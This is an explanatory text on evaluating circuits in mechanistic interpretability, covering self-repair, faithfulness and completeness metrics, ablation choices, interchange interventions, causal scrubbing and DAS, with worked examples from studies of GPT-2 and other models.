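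Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had trained GPT-2 small to tolerate missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They removed one layer's attention or MLP output at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect, which includes the responses of later components. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

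If another attention layer takes over, the network has a spare route to the answer, and the small drop hides the role that the removed layer normally plays. The MLP response involves no spare route. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This small drop correctly reflects the component's net contribution, which its direct effect of x overstates.

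Rushing and Nanda extended the finding to single heads and to ordinary text from the models' training data. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, mainly in later layers, but was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. They roughly estimated that layer normalisation accounted for up to about 30% of the repair on average. Individual neurons could also contribute, by no longer subtracting from the logit once the head was removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

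Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is less of a problem for finding a circuit's main components, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. Components near the threshold can be wrongly included or left out.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The later layer also adjusted its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output, so removing a layer in these models changes the correction that follows it. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern, so it can't explain the missing agreement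 circuit in GPT-2 Medium.

### A two-head example

Chen and colleagues describe redundancy in terms of logic gates. Two components form an OR gate if either is enough to produce the effect, an AND gate if both are needed, and an ADDER gate if their contributions add up. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" the logit of "are" is 4 higher than that of "is", and this difference comes entirely from two heads, A and B. The table shows the difference that remains after each removal. The last row adds a backup arrangement like the one in IOI.

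| How the heads work together | Without A | Without B | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either supplies the full signal | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| ADDER: each supplies half | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AND: the signal needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup: B steps in, imperfectly, if A is missing | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Removing both heads in the OR row shows that the network needs at least one of them, whereas removing one at a time would suggest that neither matters. To detect this, compare the joint drop with the sum of the separate drops. The joint drop is 4 in all three cases, but the separate drops sum to 4 for the ADDER, 0 for the OR gate and 8 for the AND gate.

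The backup arrangement also has a joint drop larger than the separate drops, which sum to 1. The researcher can distinguish it from an OR gate by recording what B contributes before and after removing A. A backup head contributes more after A is removed, whereas in an OR gate B's output stays the same because B was already supplying the full signal.

Redundancy also makes the circuit a search finds depend on the order in which it tests the heads. A procedure that tries removing A first will discard it, since the score doesn't change, and will then have to keep B. If it starts with B, it keeps A. Chen and colleagues argue that most current methods miss parts of OR gates for this reason. They recommend also restoring clean activations to a corrupt run, where either head of an OR gate restores the signal by itself.

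Testing every combination is impractical, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and redundancy can involve larger groups. It is easier to remove the suspected component, look for others whose contribution grows, and remove those as well, much as Wang and colleagues found the backup heads. This method will miss a partner whose output doesn't change, as in the OR gate above. Joint ablation also needs its own control, because removing more of the network does more general damage. If removing A and B together ruins agreement, the researcher should check that removing A and a comparable random head does not.

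A joint ablation would also help with GPT-2 Medium. If the circuits in layers 7 and 18 are redundant, removing both should damage agreement far more than removing one of them plus a random set of neurons from the other layer, equal in size to that layer's circuit. Without this test, researchers could explain away any failure to find a necessary circuit by saying that another circuit took over.

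## Running the circuit on its own: is it sufficient?

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, a researcher leaves the circuit intact, ablates the rest of the network, and compares the result with the full network. If the agreement circuit still gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", it can produce the behaviour without information from the rest of the network, at least with the replacement values used in the ablation.

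Another version of the test patches the circuit's normal activations into a run on the counterfactual prompt and checks whether the original answer returns. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, point out that the restored components also send their output to components outside the circuit, so the signal can reach the logits by other routes. Running the original prompt and ablating every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

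### The faithfulness score

Write F(M) for the full network's average score, F(C) for the score of the circuit alone, and F(∅) for the score of the empty circuit, with every component ablated. Then

faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

Suppose the full network chooses the right verb on 95% of prompts, the circuit alone on 86%, and the empty circuit on 50%, by guessing. Faithfulness is (86 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 0.8. Without subtracting the 50% baseline, the circuit would score 86/95 = 0.91, and even the empty circuit would score 50/95 = 0.53.

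The empty circuit's score depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that helps the language model Pythia-2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it answered correctly about a third of the time. When they instead resampled activations from prompts about athletes in other sports, which always supply a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 0%.

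Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components lower the score. If the full network has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit 0, and a circuit that omits those components 5, faithfulness is 1.25. The circuit does better than the network on the task, but it describes the network only as well as a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.75.

An average faithfulness of 1 can also hide failures on individual prompts. If the full network's logit difference is 4 on every prompt, and the circuit's is 7 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, average faithfulness is 1 although the circuit is off by 3 on every prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness varied widely between prompts, with a range of up to 50 percentage points across the middle half and values of tens of thousands of per cent for a few outliers.

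Because of those outliers, it matters whether we average before or after computing faithfulness. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.5, the circuit's are 3 and 1, and the empty circuit's are 0. Averaging the logit differences first gives a faithfulness of 2/3.25 = 0.62. Computing faithfulness for each prompt and then averaging gives (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues averaged last and got substantially higher values for the same circuit. It is safer to report the whole distribution of faithfulness across prompts, or at least the share of prompts on which the circuit's logit difference is close to the network's.

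### Logit difference, accuracy and KL divergence

The formula works with any score, but different scores can favour different circuits. Logit difference and accuracy usually compare a right answer with a wrong one. KL divergence compares the full network's probabilities for all tokens with the circuit's:

KL = Σ p(t) log[ p(t) / q(t) ], summed over every token t

where p(t) is the probability that the full network gives to token t and q(t) is the circuit's. It is zero when the two agree completely and has no upper limit. The table shows two invented circuits on a prompt where "are" is correct. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities.

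| | "are" | "is" | Other tokens | Logit difference | Right verb ahead? | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1.79 | Yes | 0 |
| Circuit A | 6% | 1% | 93% | 1.79 | Yes | 1.27 |
| Circuit B | 36% | 34% | 30% | 0.06 | Yes | 0.18 |

Circuit A matches the full network's logit difference between the plural and singular verbs, but gives both verbs much lower probabilities. Circuit B gives the two verbs about the same combined probability as the network does, but splits it almost evenly between them. The circuits score equally on accuracy, while A does better on logit difference and B does better on KL divergence.

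Logit difference is the right main score for the claim that a circuit determines the verb's number, and accuracy helps to show whether a drop in that difference changes the answer. KL divergence suits the broader claim that the circuit reproduces the network's predictions on these prompts. It can also rise when the circuit loses information unrelated to agreement, so interpreting a high value requires checking which tokens' probabilities changed.

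### The IOI circuit and its three criteria

Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification remains the standard example of this test. They worked backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced the signal it sent directly to a chosen later component with its value on a prompt with three unrelated names, and measured the change in the logit difference. This gave 26 heads in seven classes. For "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", they work as follows:

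| Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | After the first "John" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | Second "John" | Produce a similar signal from the Previous Token Heads' record |
| S-Inhibition | Last token | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
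| Negative Name Mover | Last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Last token | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

The circuit includes each of its 26 heads only at particular token positions, so it covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. This figure understates how much of the model the circuit needs, because it leaves out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues kept every MLP working when they ablated attention heads, and the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only together with the MLPs, whose role in the task Wang and colleagues did not explain.

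They tested the circuit against three criteria, using the average logit difference as F and mean ablation for the missing heads. **Faithfulness** requires this gap to be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The full network scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, so the circuit achieved 87% of the network's performance. This percentage comes from the normalised formula, with the empty circuit's score taken as zero.

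**Completeness** requires the circuit to include everything the network uses for the task. If two identical circuits act as an OR gate, one of them alone is perfectly faithful but only half of the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the same set of nodes K from the circuit and from the full network, and require that the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

stay small for every possible K. If K is the whole of the circuit that the researcher found, nothing remains of C, while the network still answers correctly through the other one.

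The 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when they built up K one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the network's original score. The sets built this way mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test.

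**Minimality** requires every node to matter. For each node v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other nodes such that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K is necessary because a redundant node may matter only once its partner has gone. Every node in the IOI circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the network's logit difference for some K, which is a low bar, though the more important nodes cleared it easily.

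Faithfulness needs to be checked alongside the other criteria. A simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers had a gap of only 0.1 to the full network, compared with 0.46 for the complete version. However, removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Choosing the more faithful circuit would have left out heads that affect the network's answer.

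### A circuit that improves by losing a node

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván show that these formulas don't always match the ideas behind them. In one of their examples, node A does the task perfectly by itself. Two more nodes always output −1 and +1, whatever the input, and the network adds all three outputs together. The constants cancel if both are present, but one alone ruins the answer. With zero ablation, the criteria give these results:

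| Circuit | Score | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 (the full network) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A and −1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The circuit containing A and −1 is incomplete, but removing −1 makes it complete. This is because completeness must hold for every K, including the empty set, and when K is empty the formula is just the faithfulness gap. Any unfaithful circuit is therefore incomplete, even if its problem is an extra node.

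Two of the full network's three nodes can be removed together without hurting the score, but removing either one alone ruins it, so the full network counts as minimal. If the researcher treats the pair as a single node, the network is no longer minimal. Testing groups of nodes instead of single nodes would solve this, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

The example depends partly on zero ablation, because mean or resample ablation would leave each constant unchanged. Niels and Iván note that the problem also arises when the extra nodes are only nearly constant. Real networks contain components that partly cancel each other out, such as the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers, so a researcher can't tell from a low completeness score alone whether to add nodes or remove some.

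### How much the procedure decides

Miller and colleagues list six choices in any such test: how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; which replacement values to use; which token positions to include; whether to destroy the signal or restore it; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the network. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices.

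They then retested the IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. When they defined the circuit as edges at specified token positions, which best matches what Wang and colleagues proposed, the median score was well over 100%. Resample ablation generally gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. The 87% is therefore one of many scores that reasonable procedures would give.

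In a sharper example, Makou and colleagues searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a token from an earlier occurrence of a sequence. Their search method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely change the output when resampled. With resample ablation, the circuits were right on 42% of prompts in the smallest model and 88% to 96% in the others. With mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%, and with zero ablation it fell to near chance in the three largest models. Mean ablation was therefore a harsher test than resample ablation here, although it was the gentler of the two for IOI. A likely reason is that the search had kept only the edges needed under resampling.

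The choice of ablation can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer compiled from a known program instead of trained. It outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling from another input leaves that information intact, and the correct circuit leaves out the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the correct circuit then includes the edge. An earlier study searched with resample ablation but judged the results against the circuit for zero ablation, and its three search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues judged edge-based versions of those methods against the circuit for resample ablation, all of them recovered it perfectly.

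The results differ partly because the ablations set different tasks, not just because of measurement error. With mean ablation over IOI-like prompts, the complement still supplies the constant information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zero ablation, the circuit must also supply the information that a name comes next. A researcher should choose the ablation that fits the claim, state all six choices, and check whether the conclusion holds under a reasonable alternative. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) offer software that runs six checks, because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

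### Keeping edges or keeping components

Suppose a search keeps a head in layer 6 only because of its edge to one head in layer 9. Edge-level evaluation sends the layer 6 head's normal output along that edge and a replacement value to every other later component. Source-level evaluation keeps all the head's outgoing edges, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies use source-level evaluation.

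They measured the difference on the edges that their search selected for all five sets of prompts, four with rarer or more common words and one mixed. These edges alone gave the right token on 12% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model. Source-level evaluation raised this to between 51% and 99%. The inflation grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest, Pythia-1.4B.

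These figures apply to fragments of circuits. The whole circuits in the four larger models answered at least 88% of prompts correctly when evaluated at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points to their average accuracy. The inflation is most misleading when a researcher prunes a circuit or compares the parts that several circuits share, because a fragment can look nearly complete.

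Edge-level evaluation can give the higher score, as the IOI results show, because it can cut connections that normally hold the score down. It is still preferable when a circuit is specified as a set of edges, because it tests the claim that those edges are enough. Keeping the other edges tests a larger circuit.

### Ordinary inputs on which a circuit fails

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from the full network. They tested the IOI circuit, a circuit for the greater-than task, and one for predicting the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation (the docstring task). For each circuit, they paired every one of 1,000 prompts with every one of 1,000 altered prompts, which supplied the replacement values, and computed the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full network's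 for all million pairs.

In the main test, any prompt could be paired with any altered prompt, so the replacement for a sentence about a kiss in a garden might come from one about a drink in a restaurant. In a matched version of the test, the two IOI prompts differed only in their names.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
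| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The matched results are the fairer test of the original claims. Unmatched replacements also bring in the wrong object and place, and KL divergence counts every resulting change in the predictions. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this harsher test, arguing that nothing in the explanation of the IOI circuit depends on the object or place. This reasonably challenges the explanation, but a high divergence could partly reflect changes to words other than the names.

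The IOI circuit's worst failures on matched pairs involve the names. In one prompt, Brandon and Rachel are at a store and Rachel gives someone a basketball. The full network correctly continues with "Brandon", while the circuit predicts "Rachel" with high confidence. Such cases are rare, since 99% of matched pairs have a KL divergence below 2.5, but the prompt is not unusual.

In the unmatched test, the circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. One possible explanation is that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but the dataset contains only eight objects, so this explanation is tentative. The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst unmatched cases, its most likely answer was the same as the network's.

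To bound the 99th percentile of the divergence, a researcher can use the 99.5th percentile of a random sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to make this a valid upper bound with 95% probability. No sample gives such a bound on the maximum, and the guarantee covers only prompts from the same distribution as the sample.

### The circuit track of the MIB benchmark

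The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, lets researchers compare circuit-finding methods under the same conditions. Entrants to its circuit track submit either several circuits of different sizes or an importance score for every component, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). The benchmark then plots faithfulness against circuit size and measures the area under the curve.

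For example, suppose one method finds circuits with a faithfulness of 0.8 at 20% of the edges and 0.9 at 50%, while another method's circuits score 0.3 and 0.9. If we join each method's points with straight lines, starting at 0 for the empty circuit and ending at 1 for the full network, the areas under the curves are 0.81 and 0.69. Comparing the methods only at 50% would miss this difference.

In the benchmark's original comparison, EAP-IG had the best average result. It estimates each edge's effect from gradients instead of ablating the edges one by one. In the *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, an open competition on the benchmark, the most effective additions were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined each edge's scores from different methods, for instance by taking their average, minimum or maximum.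 In another entry, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) searched for whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

A method with a good average on the benchmark can still find a poor circuit for a new task. In the larger models on Makou and colleagues' copying task, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the network's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. Part of that gap may come from the evaluation, which uses the same resample ablation as ACDC's search.

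### Whether the intact network takes this route

A sufficient circuit can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated, but the intact network may produce it differently, because the ablation can activate backup components. In an example by Niels and Iván, a circuit gets a perfect score with the help of a backup node. In the intact network, another node suppresses this backup node, so it contributes nothing.

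Comparing each component's output in the intact network with its output in the isolated circuit can reveal this, as it does for backup heads. Similar outputs are better evidence that the circuit works the same way in the intact network, though they don't rule out a parallel route.

Another useful test is to predict from the proposed circuit how the intact network will behave, then check the prediction without ablating anything. Wang and colleagues' account implies that GPT-2 small finds the correct name by detecting which name is repeated and choosing the other. They therefore added a sentence that repeated the correct name too, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day." The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a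 sentence was not enough to cause the errors. This supports the claim that the intact network relies on repetition, but any set of heads that detects repeated names would produce the same errors.

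## Swapping the value the circuit carries

Ablating the agreement circuit or running it alone doesn't identify what information its output carries. An interchange intervention tests this directly by giving the circuit a singular or plural value and checking whether the model produces "is" or "are" to match. General damage might lower the model's confidence in "is", but it would not reliably make the verb match the value.

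### One swap, step by step

The prompt that the network runs on is called the base, and the prompt that supplies the circuit's value is the source. For the agreement task, the steps are:

1. Choose a base, "The key to the cabinet", and a source, "The keys to the cabinet".
2. Work out the prediction. The hypothesised algorithm finds the subject's number and picks the matching verb. With the number set to the source's value, plural, it outputs "are".
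3. Run the network on the source and save the vector that the circuit adds to the residual stream at the last token.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace the circuit's output with the saved vector and let the later layers run normally.
5. Check whether the verb with the higher logit is the predicted one.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that pass:

IIA = (pairs where the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap) / (all pairs)

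The table shows five pairs with invented results.

| Base | Source | Predicted | Network's answer | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | The keys to the cabinet | are | are | Yes |
| The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinet | is | is | Yes |
| The keys to the cabinet | The dogs near the cat | are | are | Yes |
| The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinets | is | are | No |
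| The key to the cabinet | The key to the cabinets | is | are | No |

The IIA is 3/5, or 60%. In both failures, the source has a singular subject and a plural distractor. All five answers fit a different hypothesis, that the circuit carries whether any noun in the prompt is plural. The IIA for that variable is therefore 100%. The first three pairs alone could not have distinguished the two hypotheses.

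The third pair is weak evidence for either, because its base and source require the same verb. If half the pairs were like this, a circuit with no effect on the verb would score 50% in a model that always chose correctly. It is better to report separate scores for pairs that should change the answer and pairs that should not.

A swap can also succeed because the circuit carries the verb the model has already chosen. To test for this, a researcher can pair the base "Yesterday the key to the cabinet", which calls for "was", with the source "The keys to the cabinet". After the swap, the model should switch to "were" if the circuit carries the subject's number, or to "are" if it carries the chosen verb.

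How much an accuracy shows also depends on the number of possible answers. Lepori and colleagues' 98% for a² in the arithmetic network is an accuracy of this kind. Guessing would score below 1% there, because there are 113 possible answers, but 50% when the choice is between "is" and "are".

### Path patching, causal scrubbing and DAS

Three related methods also replace internal values with values from other inputs, but they test different hypotheses.

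| Method | What the researcher has to state | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | The variable, where it is, and how the answer depends on it | A particular new answer |
| Path patching | Which paths through the network matter | No change when the other paths carry values from another input |
| Causal scrubbing | What each component represents | No change when a component's value comes from an input that agrees on that property |
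| Distributed alignment search | The variable, how the answer depends on it, the layer and position, and the number of dimensions | A particular new answer, after training has found the right directions |

**Path patching** began as a way to measure the signal that one attention head sends to another. Wang and colleagues rerun the original prompt but replace the sending head's output with its output on an altered prompt. They hold the other heads at their original outputs and let the MLPs recompute. They save the value that reaches the receiving head, then insert it into a final run on the original prompt. Any change in the answer must have come through the chosen connection, because the other heads could not pass the signal on.

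In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended this to any set of paths. They studied two induction heads in a two-layer transformer. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. A hypothesis about the heads scored 0% if it did no better than ignoring both of them, and 100% if it reproduced the model's loss on every token. The standard account of induction scored 28.2%. Adding paths raised the score to 73.5%, partly because one head also favoured words that had appeared earlier, regardless of what came before them.

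As with other tests of sufficiency, a high score doesn't show that the list of paths is complete. It also doesn't show what information the paths carry.

**Causal scrubbing** adds a claim about meaning. For the agreement circuit, a researcher could replace the output on "The key to the cabinet" with the output on "The dog near the cats", which also has a singular subject. If the subject's number is all that matters in the circuit's output, the model should do as well as before. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning*, measure the result with a normalised loss:

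recovered performance = [L(scrubbed) − L(random)] / [L(model) − L(random)]

Here L(model) is the intact model's loss, L(scrubbed) is its loss after the replacements, and L(random) is the loss of a model that gives every token the same logit. If these are 0.1, 0.37 and 2.8, the recovered performance is (0.37 − 2.8)/(0.1 − 2.8) = 0.9.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a confident network has a very high loss when it answers for the wrong input, so using that loss as the baseline makes even poor hypotheses score well. With a baseline of 10 instead of 2.8, the example above would score 0.97. They suggest the loss of a uniform guess as a better baseline, and Brinkmann and colleagues use it.

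Scrubbing swaps in values from inputs that share the relevant property and checks that the network's answer stays the same, so a component that does nothing also passes. The researcher should therefore also swap in values from inputs that differ in that property, and check that the answer changes.

**Distributed alignment search (DAS)** is for variables that occupy only part of a component's output. A circuit might carry the subject's number in one direction and unrelated information in others, and swapping the whole output would change both. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe it, the researcher fixes the number of dimensions and trains a map of the activations by gradient descent. The aim is that swapping those dimensions makes the network give the algorithm's answers. In the usual version the map is linear and amounts to a rotation.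 For a single direction v of length 1, the swap changes the base vector b to

b + (v · s − v · b)v

where s is the source vector. A probe learns to predict a label, whereas DAS learns to produce an output. It can therefore find a direction that controls the answer even if the network does not normally use that direction.

### Swapping the signal in the IOI circuit

In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads signal which name to avoid, and the Name Mover Heads copy the other one. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, swapped each signal between prompts in GPT-2 small, using 200 prompt pairs for each of three random seeds.

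The comparison covered three systems: a condensed circuit from a model retrained to perform the task through fewer edges, a circuit with the same task accuracy from the model with its original weights frozen, and the whole unmodified model. The table shows the share of pairs on which the answer changed as predicted.

| What was swapped | Condensed circuit | Matched frozen circuit | Unmodified model |
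|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition signal | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Name Mover output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Random edges, S-Inhibition hypothesis | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sham hypothesis, on a different task | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The S-Inhibition results support Wang and colleagues' account, since the controls almost never produced the predicted answer. But the 0.930 comes from a model retrained to match the original model's outputs, and Senthil Kumar notes that matching outputs does not constrain the internal steps. The figure for GPT-2 small itself is 0.645, so the swapped signal did not determine the answer in about a third of the pairs, possibly because other components still carried information about the base prompt.

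Circuit size may explain part of the gap between the two circuits, because the condensed circuit had 58 edges and the matched one had 256. When Senthil Kumar cut the frozen circuit to the condensed circuit's size, its task performance fell to chance in two of the three seeds. In the third seed, it still performed the task reasonably well, and its swap succeeded on 84.5% of pairs, compared with 96.5% for the condensed circuit.

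The Name Mover swap succeeds almost every time in all three systems, but it is a much easier test. These heads write the name itself, so the swap supplies a nearly finished answer. The S-Inhibition swap is more informative because the rest of the model still has to turn the signal into a name.

### Probes and swaps on a tree-search task

Brinkmann and colleagues combined probes, patching and causal scrubbing in one study. They trained a six-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, to find paths through trees of 16 nodes. Each prompt listed the tree's edges, then a goal and the root, and the model had to output the path from the root to the goal. It was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

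They proposed that the model works backwards from the goal. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of the edge's end. Each later layer uses these stored edges to climb one level, so the model can trace up to five edges before it predicts the next node.

Linear probes supported the first step. They were scored by F1, which penalises both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect classifier. At the end of each edge, the score for identifying the whole edge rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the start of each edge, it reached only 0.19, as expected, because attention in this model can't look ahead to the next token.

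Causal scrubbing was the main test of the climb. Under the hypothesis, the head in layer 4, for example, writes the node three edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced that head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that place, and did the equivalent for the other layers. On paths of up to five edges, the model recovered close to 100% of its performance. This is strong evidence that the other differences between the trees didn't matter to what the heads contributed. The evidence is weaker for the last layer on short paths. Brinkmann and colleagues say the head in that layer stops climbing once the root is close enough to the goal, so it may pass the test because it has little left to do.

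On longer paths, the hypothesis still fitted the first four layers, but scrubbing the last two made the model confidently wrong. Brinkmann and colleagues traced part of the difference to extra climbs that start from other nodes. The model stores these partial paths at positions whose tokens are no longer needed, such as commas. A linear probe recovered the stored paths with an F1 score of 0.93. Patching in values from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones.

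The probe alone would have suggested that the model always relies on the stored paths. Patching showed when the model relies on them, and that they do not fully determine its answer on long paths. To explain the rest of its behaviour there, Brinkmann and colleagues describe a fallback that favours the current node's children that have children of their own. The evidence for this fallback comes from probes and from inspecting the last two heads, not from a swap, so it is weaker than the evidence for the climb. All the analysis used edge lists ordered from the leaves up to the root, although the training data listed edges in random order.

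### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping part of an activation can give the predicted answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The third value carries x to the output. The first also contains x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

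Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Swapping only h1 or only h2 leaves the output at 1. Now swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0):

- v · s − v · b = 5/√2 − 1/√2 = 4/√2
- the change is (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0)
- the new hidden values are (3, 2, 1)
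- the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The swap works perfectly without changing h3. The difference between the inputs comes from h1, and the swap transfers half of it to h2, which then changes the output. No input to the network produces a nonzero h2.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden values but outputs a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name position in the IOI task, meaning whether the correct name comes first or second. They searched the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP (counting from zero) and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference between the names, and the percentage of answers that flipped. A reduction above 100% means that the model favoured the wrong name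 on average.

| What was swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream: same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

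In the MLP, most of the effect depended on activations that can't influence the output, and swapping all of the MLP's activations had the opposite effect. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with DAS having located something the MLP learned.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, object to calling such results illusions. They argue that real representations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a large disconnected part does not make a direction false.

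To show this, they apply the test to h3 in the small network. The part of (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that carries the signal. But their calculation doesn't rescale the vector to length 1, as the swap formula requires. With rescaling, the output is 5. Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction also gives 5, because the part of it that can affect the output points the same way. Only one direction can affect the output of such a small network, so the test can't separate faithful directions from misleading ones there. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would make their misleading direction look like the faithful one.

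Wu and colleagues' objection to the IOI evidence is more persuasive. The model gets over 90% of the prompts right, and they regard flipping 4% of its answers as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can shrink by a large fraction without changing the model's answer. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model still chooses the correct name. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that supplies half of the necessary change can still matter.

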